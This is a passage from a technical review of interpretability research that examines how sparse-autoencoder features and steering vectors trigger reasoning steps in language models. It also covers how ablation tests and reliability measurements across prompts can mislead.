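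To check the names, a person labelled the 15 categories of another model without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one didn't. Where they differed, the person tended to name a subject ("calculate physical properties"), while o4-mini tended to name an operation ("applying known formulas"). Some categories may therefore be closer to topics than to skills.

The categories also seemed stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE with different seeds, 93% of its features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a large SAE. But this test may have been too easy, because the paper's appendix reports that different categories within the same SAE had decoder directions with cosine similarities near 1, so even unrelated categories could count as a match.

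### A trained vector for each category

Venhoff and colleagues did not steer with the SAE's decoder directions. An SAE finds directions that explain variation in the activations, and these need not be the directions that cause a behaviour. They used the SAE only to label moments in the text, and trained a separate steering vector for each category:

1. The reasoning model writes solutions to about 9,800 questions. The base model reads them, and the researchers mark every token where its top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
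2. The SAE assigns each marked token to a category, using the reasoning model's activation.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to make the steered base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

At a token in category *c*, steering changes the base model's activation *x* to

*x′* = *x* + *α*(*x*, *c*) *v*_c

Here *v*_c is the vector for the category, and *α* is a strength that a small extra network calculates from the activation. The researchers train this network together with the vectors.

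The finished system, called a hybrid model, runs both the base model and the reasoning model on the text so far. If both predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. If they disagree, the SAE selects a category, and that category's vector steers the base model as it generates the token. The reasoning model therefore determines when to steer and which vector to use, but the base model generates the text.

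The main score is the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes. If the base model scores 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, the hybrid closes 20.7 of the 34.7 points, or about 60%.

The researchers tested three kinds of reasoning model. DeepSeek's distilled models learned by imitating solutions written by its larger model, R1. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models learned by reinforcement learning alone, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and, for comparison, the gap recovered on GSM8K.

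| Reasoning model | Base model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% | −3.0% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% | −3.4% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18.3% | 22.2% | 12.9% |
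| R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 49.7% | 87.8% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 93.6% | 12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 29.1% | 22.7% |

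The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models across these two benchmarks and a third set of maths problems. The paper gives an average of 11% for distilled models, but the results average 11% only if QwQ-32B is counted as one of them. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

The three pairs that share Qwen2.5-32B as their base model give the clearest comparison. Their reasoning models all score between 95% and 99% on MATH-500. Steering adds about 21 points when ORZ-32B guides it, but only about 5 when either of the other two reasoning models does. The very high percentages for the small ORZ models are less impressive, because ORZ-0.5B is only 9 points better than its base model.

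In one MATH-500 problem, the hybrid based on ORZ-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1. It first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried particular values. With a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, it reached the correct answer, 17, though it never proved that this was the maximum. The base model on its own got the problem wrong.

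### Two versions, two sets of ablations

An earlier version of the paper had very different results. Its best hybrid, which used QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, recovered 91% of the gap on MATH-500, and its worst result was 3.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B. In the revised version, the hybrid with QwQ-32B recovers 14.3%. The method changed in several ways between the versions, so it's hard to say what caused the drop. In the earlier version, the reasoning model also picked among candidate tokens, which gave it more direct influence on the text.

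The earlier version also tested the system with parts removed or randomized. One of these parts was a bias vector, a steering vector that wasn't specific to any category.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| Bias vector alone | 76.8% |
| Random vectors in place of category vectors | 77.2% |
| Category vectors at random times | 77.8% |
| Full system | 84.4% |

The bias vector alone provided 13.4 points of the full system's 21-point gain. Random or badly timed vectors did at most one point better, while the right vectors at the right times added about 7. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on triggering a particular step at a particular moment. It could have come from a general shift towards working in steps, like the reasoning mode discussed earlier.

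The revised version gives stronger evidence for individual steps. Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrids for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, which each recover about 77% of the gap on average over MATH-500 and GSM8K. Choosing the category at random cut the recovery to 20–28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions made the smaller hybrid slightly worse than its base model, but the larger one still recovered 28%.

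So the choice of vector clearly matters, and so does the timing. But none of these controls tests a single vector trained on all the categories together, which would be the closest equivalent of the old bias vector. If that single vector recovered, say, 50% of the gap, much of the effect would again be general.

### How much the reasoning model contributes

Besides determining when to steer, the reasoning model gives the hybrid information about where the base model is going wrong. Suppose the base model is about to write that 17 × 6 = 112, and the reasoning model would write 102. They disagree about the middle digit, so the system steers just before the mistake. If 0 was the base model's second choice, steering it slightly in a suitable direction could be enough to correct the digit.

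Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied to a small share of the tokens, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers token by token. That seems right for a whole solution, but a solution can go wrong at only one or two tokens, and a signal at those tokens is very useful.

The categories that the hybrids used most suggest another explanation for the weak results with distilled models. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, 82% of the steering was for restating the problem and 17% was for "metacognitive markers". For ORZ-32B, the most common category was performing calculations, at 37%. The distilled models' vectors may have mostly reproduced R1's writing style, which would do little to improve accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues believe that distillation teaches new mechanisms, but they accept that how they trained the vectors could also be the cause.

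The hybrids' gains might also be smaller against a stronger baseline. The researchers gave the base models a plain question-and-answer prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering, not the prompt. But as described above, two well-chosen opening tokens raised another base model's MATH-500 score by 36 points, while the best hybrid gained 21 points on the same benchmark. Giving the base model a good opening first would show how much steering later in the solution adds.

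### A backtracking direction that works only after training

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one reasoning step, backtracking, in one of the same pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-8B. They used a difference of means instead of an SAE. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where the solutions backtracked. They averaged the activations shortly before those places, then subtracted the average activation at comparable positions across the whole set.

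The most effective vectors came from positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The model had not yet written "wait" at that point, so the vectors can't simply record that word.

The researchers computed one vector from the reasoning model's activations and another from the base model's activations on the same text. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model at layer 10 made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model evidently represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response.

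Steering with vectors for deduction or setting up the problem had much less effect. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though not as often as the backtracking vector did. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector does not directly promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do promote such words, but they were worse at causing backtracking. This is fairly good evidence that a direction can trigger a step without directly promoting the words that usually begin it.

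Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm". They checked this measure against judgements by GPT-4o and people, but did not test whether the extra backtracking corrected any mistakes. It may often correct none. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer a model already had.

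The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is active on a lot of text without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that work together, partly because steering had an effect at moderate strengths but not at small ones. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues write that they don't know what concept the direction represents. They investigated whether it might be uncertainty but got no clear result.

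Steering did not make the base model backtrack, and the hybrid for the same distilled pair recovered almost none of the gap. Both results fit the idea that distillation taught the model a new response to information that the base model already had. The steering result may therefore not contradict the title *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, although a base model that already knew how to backtrack might be expected to do so when steered.

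### What reasoning training teaches

Venhoff and colleagues now limit their main claim to reinforcement learning. They think it mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it tends to build on what the model can already do, while distillation makes a model imitate a teacher that may work in unfamiliar ways.

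Other evidence supports this conclusion. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which base models caught up with models trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts at each problem. They also cite a study in which distillation and other training on written solutions produced many new attention heads involved in reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a chain of thought as a series of switches between hidden states, and finds that reasoning models have more distinct patterns of switching than their base models. Transplanting these patterns into base models improved their performance on hard problems. This supports the view that the organisation of steps matters, although it doesn't rule out changes to the steps themselves.

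The gains from training models in their non-thinking mode, discussed earlier, also fit this view. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of them to behaviour that previously belonged to the thinking mode.

Hu and colleagues cite contrary evidence from work in which models trained with reinforcement learning found solutions that their base models did not. They suggest that both findings could be right, because this training may extend a model's abilities when the model already has the basic skills and needs to learn to combine them. Part of the disagreement is about words, because a new combination of old skills could count either as a new skill or as learning when to use the old ones.

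For now, the claim is most convincing for the ORZ models on school and competition maths. Even there, 40% to 50% of the gap on MATH-500 remained unexplained for the two larger hybrids. Longer training on harder problems might teach a model more than when to use each reasoning step.

### Choosing a strategy in the middle of a solution

The hybrid needs a second model to guide it. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang and colleagues instead steered a reasoning model with its own SAE features. They looked for features that control five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying an answer in a different way, and exploring a hypothesis.

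They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the last layer of R1-Distill-8B, a Llama model, and Qwen3-8B, and chose features in two stages. In the first stage, they made a short list of keywords for each strategy. The list for backtracking was "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". They used the logit lens to find the ten words that each feature promotes most, and kept a feature if at least two of the ten were keywords and it promoted each of those keywords strongly enough. This left 143 features in the Llama model and 357 in Qwen.

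In the second stage, they steered with each remaining feature for 512 tokens, starting partway through solutions to 50 competition problems. GPT-4o judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more than the unsteered text did, and the researchers kept the features that succeeded most often. Of the features that reached this stage, 61% in Llama and 52% in Qwen could control a strategy, compared with 33% and 27% of the same number of features chosen by ReasonScore.

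The table shows how often the chosen features and three other methods increased backtracking on new problems, as judged by a majority vote of three language models. The last column averages the results across all five strategies, both models and both benchmarks.

| Method | Llama, AIME | Qwen, AIME | Llama, GPQA | Qwen, GPQA | All strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the keywords more likely | 30% | 39% | 29% | 40% | 45% |
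| Insert a written instruction | 21% | 12% | 35% | 17% | 47% |
| Contrastive steering vector | 67% | 55% | 61% | 80% | 67% |
| SAE feature | 69% | 78% | 78% | 81% | 81% |

The SAE features did best overall. For backtracking, they did much better than the contrastive vectors in two of the four tests and about as well in the other two.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the features represent more than keywords, because making the keywords more likely was much less effective than using the features. In one example, making the keywords more likely led the model to write "another" but keep testing values as before, while the SAE feature led it to write "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach".

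The choice of layer argues for a more modest reading. Like the last-layer vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained, these features can affect the rest of the solution only through the words the model writes. The SAE feature probably works better than the keyword list because it adjusts the whole vocabulary at once, which lets it produce a natural opening for a new approach. (In Qwen, features from layers beyond the 20th worked about as well, and those in the earlier of these layers could in principle do more.)

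The judges also counted how often a strategy appeared without assessing whether it was useful. In an example of successful backtracking, the steered model wrote "let me recall that in the initial calculation" and repeated an area it had found earlier. The text contains one of the keywords and refers back to a previous step, but the model hasn't found a mistake in that step.

### Correcting wrong answers

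Fang and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by trying to correct wrong answers. They added "wait" to the end of the faulty reasoning and steered the text that followed. For each case, a small network chose one of 15 features, having been trained on which features had led to correct answers on other problems. The table shows the share of wrong answers each method corrected.

| Model | Benchmark | "Wait" alone | Contrastive vector | SAE feature |
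|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-8B | MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| | AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| | GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| | AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| | GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

On average, the SAE features corrected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than "wait" alone did. The paper calls this a 7-point improvement in accuracy, but it applies only to answers that were initially wrong. On MATH-500, 495 of the Llama model's 4,000 answers were wrong. Correcting another 12% of those would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points, if someone knew which answers to correct.

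The method is limited as a switch because it relies on an answer key to determine whether to intervene. The network only selects which strategy to use. In ordinary use, without an answer key, the same steering might lead the model to abandon correct answers.

The researchers also subtracted the verification feature throughout the Llama model's answers to AIME 2024. The model verified its work about 30% less often and wrote 14% less. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

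### Deciding when to intervene without an answer key

In *Latent Reward Steering*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a small extra network to help decide when to steer. They reused the SAEs that Venhoff and colleagues had released for ORZ-7B and ORZ-1.5B, which have 10 and 5 features respectively. They trained the network to estimate from the feature strengths how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. While the model writes a new solution, the system steers if this estimate is low or if the model was unsure of its previous token. It steers by adjusting the feature strengths in the direction that raises the estimate.

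The results for ORZ-7B show why a rule for timing could matter.

| Benchmark | No steering | Steering at every token | Steering at selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.3% | 30.8% | 39.4% |

In a sample of 398 problems, selective steering changed 17.3% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong. An experiment on wrong answers alone can't measure how often steering spoils right ones. The steered solutions also contained more course corrections, although the researchers had not set the system to encourage any particular behaviour.

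This system does not work as a switch for a single reasoning step. It intervened about 725 times per problem, on roughly 28% of the tokens, and could change all the features at once. The researchers treat the features' names as rough guides, not as descriptions of what the features cause. Selective steering also reduces the total amount of steering, which may itself help, since the researchers found that moderate strengths worked better than high ones. Steering at a random 28% of tokens would show whether the improvement came from choosing the right moments or just from intervening less.

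## Testing whether the model needs the feature

Turning a feature on shows how the later layers respond to its direction, but not whether the model normally relies on that direction. For example, He and colleagues used a feature to start reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, but that feature seems to have been nearly inactive in most answers where a prompt had started the reasoning instead.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature, but the result depends on what researchers replace the feature with and what they compare the ablation with.

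### Zero, the mean or a value from another prompt

Ablation is a kind of clamping, which changes a feature's strength from *z* to a chosen value *c* by adding (*c* − *z*)*d* to the activation. Zero ablation sets *c* to 0. Mean ablation sets *c* to the feature's average strength over a set of texts, and patching sets it to the feature's strength on a different prompt.

Suppose a "work in steps" feature has a strength of 8 on a prompt that asks for reasoning, an average strength of 7 over many such prompts, and a strength of 1 when the same problem comes with a request for a direct answer. Zero ablation subtracts 8*d*, patching from the direct prompt subtracts 7*d*, and mean ablation subtracts only *d*. Mean ablation leaves this feature almost fully on, so a researcher who averages only over reasoning texts could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need it.

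Zero ablation avoids that problem but can create activations that the model never produces itself. Arora and colleagues mention this risk and use mean ablation for their main results on neurons. The risk is smaller for a single SAE feature, because most features are already zero on most tokens. The risk grows when researchers zero many features at once.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), bases its tests on patching because patching uses only values that the model produces. The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment tests. Patching from a direct prompt for the same problem tests whether the feature carries the instruction to reason. Patching from a different problem with the same instruction tests whether the feature carries anything about the problem, as a feature in the reasoning procedure should.

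### Controls for general damage

Almost any change to the activations can make a model slightly worse, so researchers need to ablate other features for comparison. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 problems normally, 30 without the candidate feature and 55 without a random feature of the same strength. Removing the random feature loses 5 answers, so only about 25 of the 30 answers lost without the candidate count as evidence about it.

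When an experiment removes several features at once, the control should match the length of the total change to the activation, not just the strength of each feature. Removing 25 features that each have a strength of 2 changes the activation by a vector of length 2 × √25 = 10 if their directions are perpendicular, but 50 if they all point the same way. Matching the total length matters because related features tend to overlap more than random ones. He et al. suppressed 25 reasoning features without a control of this kind.

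The other control is an unrelated task, preferably one with similar output. If a model stops solving maths problems after an ablation but can still write a coherent 400-word summary of a story, the ablation hasn't broken the model's ability to write at length.

### Single-word features across layers and SAEs

Ablation is easier to test on features whose role is obvious. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". They analyzed 3.9 million features in six models.

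The ablations used features whose decoder direction was much closer to one word's embedding (the vector that represents the word when it enters the model) than to any other's. Each feature was set to zero wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text. The measure was the change in the model's score for that word as the next token, compared with the effect of ablating random features of similar strength from the same SAE.

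The table shows the seven combinations of model and SAE family tested at nearly every layer. The last column gives the share of features whose word stayed within twice its original rank after the ablation, according to the logit lens at the same layer.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
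| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Ablation lowered the word's score significantly more than the control did in 178 of 208 layers, but many of the effects were small. With Gemma Scope features in Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If nothing else changes, a drop of 0.02 reduces the odds of the word by 2%, and a drop of 0.26 reduces them by 23%.

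In the same model and SAE family, ablating early features disrupted later layers about seven times as much in total as ablating late features. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features support later processing while late features act directly on the output. That is plausible, but an early layer also has many more layers after it, so we should expect a larger total.

The random features were a weak control, because there is little reason for them to affect one particular word. Cho and colleagues therefore also tested the features closest in direction to the word's embedding, excluding single-word features. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.475 for single-word features and 0.035 for this control. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the drops were 1.908 and 1.318, so much of the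 effect there may come from removing any direction close to the word's embedding.

The test may also miss what the model mainly uses a feature for. Many of these features are active when the model has just read the word, but the score is for writing the same word again. A lower score shows only that the feature pushes the model towards the word.

According to the paper's abstract, Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features matter to later layers while Llama Scope features are redundant, on the same base model. But the Llama Scope SAEs were for Llama models and the others were for Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. "Redundant" is also a strong word, because ablating the features lowered the score more in Llama 3.1 8B than in any other model, and a word can lose much of its score and still keep its rank.

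The comparisons within one model are more convincing. In Gemma 3 1B, ablation had a significant effect in twice as many layers with BatchTopK features as with Gemma Scope features. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered its score by 0.38 with one SAE and 2.72 with the other. The type of SAE doesn't explain these differences. Across 627 matched words, BatchTopK features had larger effects than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features, but in a controlled test on one layer, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK ones. Since results can vary this much between SAEs even for a single-word feature, researchers should repeat an ablation of a skill feature with a second SAE.

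### Features that match a concept but don't respond to it

Ablating a feature has no effect if the feature was already inactive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines how often this happens in the toy model described earlier, which represents 22 artificial concepts well. It compares a well-trained TopK SAE that has 4 active features with a deliberately degraded one that has 13.

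The researcher paired each concept with the feature whose decoder direction matched it best, ignoring the sign, and counted the concept as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. The researcher then ran inputs containing only that concept and called the feature "causally inert" if none of them activated it. This definition covers only whether a feature responds to its concept, so adding an inert feature's direction may still have an effect.

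The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE and 9% in the well-trained one. The 77% comes from the first run, where 17 of the 22 best matches were inert, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as passing the 0.90 bar. In a later run with stricter control over randomness, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE (17%) and 2 of 22 in the well-trained one (9%). The later run gives the better estimate of how often a feature that looks right fails to respond.

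All five inert matches in the later run occurred because the SAE learned one feature for two concepts that point in opposite directions. Concepts 1 and 8, for instance, are almost exactly opposite, and their shared feature pointed towards concept 1. Since feature strengths can't be negative, this feature was active whenever concept 1 was present and never when concept 8 was. Ignoring the sign, its direction still matched concept 8 with a cosine similarity of 0.9997.

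Ablating the feature had no effect on concept 8, but steering with a negative strength raised the output for concept 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Something similar could happen with reasoning. If an SAE had a feature for answering immediately and the reasoning mode was its exact opposite, ablating that feature while the model reasoned would change nothing, but pushing it below zero could start the reasoning.

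These percentages come from a tiny synthetic model, so they don't predict the rates in a language model. The paper also includes a small check on GPT-2 with 83 concepts, such as astronomy and law. The threshold had to be lowered to 0.5, and only seven features passed, including one that was inert. For the features that passed, ablation typically changed the target's output only 1.6 times as much as the other outputs, compared with 134 times in the well-trained toy SAE.

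### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can make a feature look unimportant because the rest of the model compensates, which researchers call self-repair. For example, a later component might contribute more once an earlier one is removed. Some compensation is automatic, because most models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block reads it. Suppose the residual stream vector is (3, 4), and the 3 comes from the feature. The vector's length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the block reads (0.6, 0.8). Without the feature, the vector is (0, 4) and the block reads (0, 1), so the remaining signal is 25% stronger.

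To detect self-repair, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original outputs. If the behaviour degrades much more than it did in the first ablation, those components had been compensating. The share of words that kept their rank in Cho and colleagues' study doesn't measure self-repair, because the researchers read the rank at the same layer as the ablation, before any later component could respond.

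Other features may also carry the same information. Suppose two features each contribute 4 to a signal, and the model checks its work whenever the total is at least 4. Removing either one alone doesn't affect the checking, but removing both stops it. Absorption can create the same problem by moving part of a skill into narrower features. Mueller and colleagues note more generally that the effects of separate ablations may not predict the effect of a joint one.

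Cho and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In TopK SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ablating a single-word feature lowered the word's score by 0.152 on average when the SAE allowed 25 active features, but by only 0.036 when it allowed 100. The model was the same in both cases, so an ablation can seem to show that the model doesn't need a feature when the SAE has only split the information among its features differently.

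The opposite error is to conclude that the model needs a feature when removing it only disrupted the later layers. If two features almost always occur together, removing one creates a combination the model rarely produces, and the later layers may work poorly on it even if the task never required the removed feature. Researchers can check for this by comparing several kinds of ablation. If the skill disappears when they set the feature to zero but survives when they patch in a low value from a real prompt, the unusual activation may have caused the failure.

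### Locating the variables of an algorithm

The tests so far measure whether the model's performance gets worse. A stricter test is to predict exactly how its answer should change. For example, adding the last digits in 17 + 25 = 42 produces a 1 to carry, while 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. If certain features hold the carried digit, patching their values from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32.

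Mueller and colleagues ran such tests with several ways of dividing up an activation. For SAE features and for the activation's individual numbers (which they call neurons), they trained a mask to select which ones to patch. They also used distributed alignment search, a supervised method that trains new directions specifically to pass the test. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The second task is to track the position of the correct option in easy science questions, and the third is to track which country a city is in.

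| What they patched | Carried digit | Position of the answer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 54% (65%) | 74% (84%) | 58% (64%) |
| Individual numbers | 47% (58%) | 69% (82%) | 53% (59%) |
| SAE features | 38% (55%) | 55% (67%) | 50% (57%) |
| Whole activation | 35% (45%) | 47% (72%) | 47% (53%) |

The SAE features did worse than both the trained directions and the individual numbers. The trained directions had an obvious advantage, but the individual numbers did not, since the same kind of mask selected them and the SAE features. Mueller and colleagues used publicly released SAEs, and better ones might improve the results. Still, these results give no reason to prefer SAE features for a variable that researchers can already define.

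No method located the carried digit convincingly. Results were at chance for Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success for Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried digit, or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this kind of test, although more flexible methods can also fit the test more easily.

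*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) makes the first suggestion more plausible. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features gave a rough estimate of the sum, near 92, and another computed from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Llama may add differently from Claude, but a search for a carry feature can fail because the model uses another procedure.

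### Swapping one step of a procedure

Lindsey and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that features can act as steps in a procedure. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE. The transcoder is trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects the next.

Researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the tracing suggested two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model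 could explain a wrong answer, but it is unlikely to explain why the model named the capital of the state whose features they had activated.

An addition feature passed a similar test. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active on sums, tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature seems to do part of the calculation, which none of the reasoning features discussed earlier has been shown to do.

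These interventions were often stronger than an ordinary ablation, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength. The results are therefore better evidence that the model can use the features in this way than that it would fail without them. The researchers also present the swaps as case studies and give no success rate. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they highlight the successes. In a related experiment on rhyming poems, they activated a feature for a planned rhyme word before the model wrote the second line. Across 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

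Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 questions, using ordinary neurons. For the Dallas question, they sorted 23 neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role.

They then varied a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal strength on all 50 questions. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently still found the state, so the change affected only the last step. But the neuron might only signal that the answer should be a capital, while other neurons supply the name.

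## Measuring reliability across prompts, strengths and combinations

A feature that raises a model's average score may still lower the score on many prompts. Its effect may also change at another strength, or when a researcher adds a second feature. Ablation doesn't show any of this, so researchers have to measure it separately.

### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 maths problems, and turning up either of two features raises this to 60.

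| Feature turned up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 |
| A | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 60 |

Both features give the same accuracy, but feature B makes 40% of the answers that were right without it wrong, compared with 4% for feature A. Feature B could still be more useful if someone could tell in advance which problems it helps with.

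Some answers would change even without steering, because models usually pick tokens with some randomness. If a second unsteered run corrects 8 answers and spoils 8, only about 12 of feature B's 20 spoiled answers can be attributed to steering. Small test sets also make the measured rates uncertain. A feature that spoils none of 30 answers could still spoil nearly 10% of answers in a larger test.

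Many studies use a more sensitive measure. Researchers ask the model questions with two possible answers and subtract its score for the other answer from its score for the intended one. If steering raises the difference from −3 to −1, it has moved the model toward the intended answer, although the model still picks the other one. Researchers call a prompt anti-steerable if steering lowers the difference. This measure detects small effects, but readers also need to know how many answers changed.

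### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about an assistant's personality and attitudes, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They tested the vectors on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' scores against steering strength, and called its slope steerability.

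In several datasets, almost half of the prompts had a negative slope, partly because of the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the intended answer, but many vectors still worked better when it was a particular letter, such as B.

In an invented example, a vector adds 2 to the score of the intended answer and 3 to the score of whichever answer is labelled B. The intended answer's lead over the other answer then changes by 2 + 3 = 5 when the intended answer is B, but by 2 − 3 = −1 when it is A. If the prompts are split evenly between these cases, the average change is +2, even though the vector shifts the scores towards the wrong answer on half of them. A reasoning feature could have a similar fault if it promoted both checking and a particular layout, and the layout suited only some problems.

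The slope can also be misleading. If the difference is 0 at strength −1, 2 at strength 0 and 1 at strength 1, the fitted slope is +0.5, but steering at strength 1 gives a worse result than not steering. Comparing each strength with no steering avoids this problem.

Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions in the prompt to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The vectors often still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with the old and new instructions. This is a problem for using the vectors as switches, because people most want a switch when the model doesn't already show the behaviour.

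### Can researchers predict which vectors will work?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for the cause of these failures in the data used to build the vectors. It tests the same Llama model on 36 of the same datasets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts per dataset. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

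Each training pair contains the same question twice, once with the intended answer and once with the other answer. The study measures the cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector.

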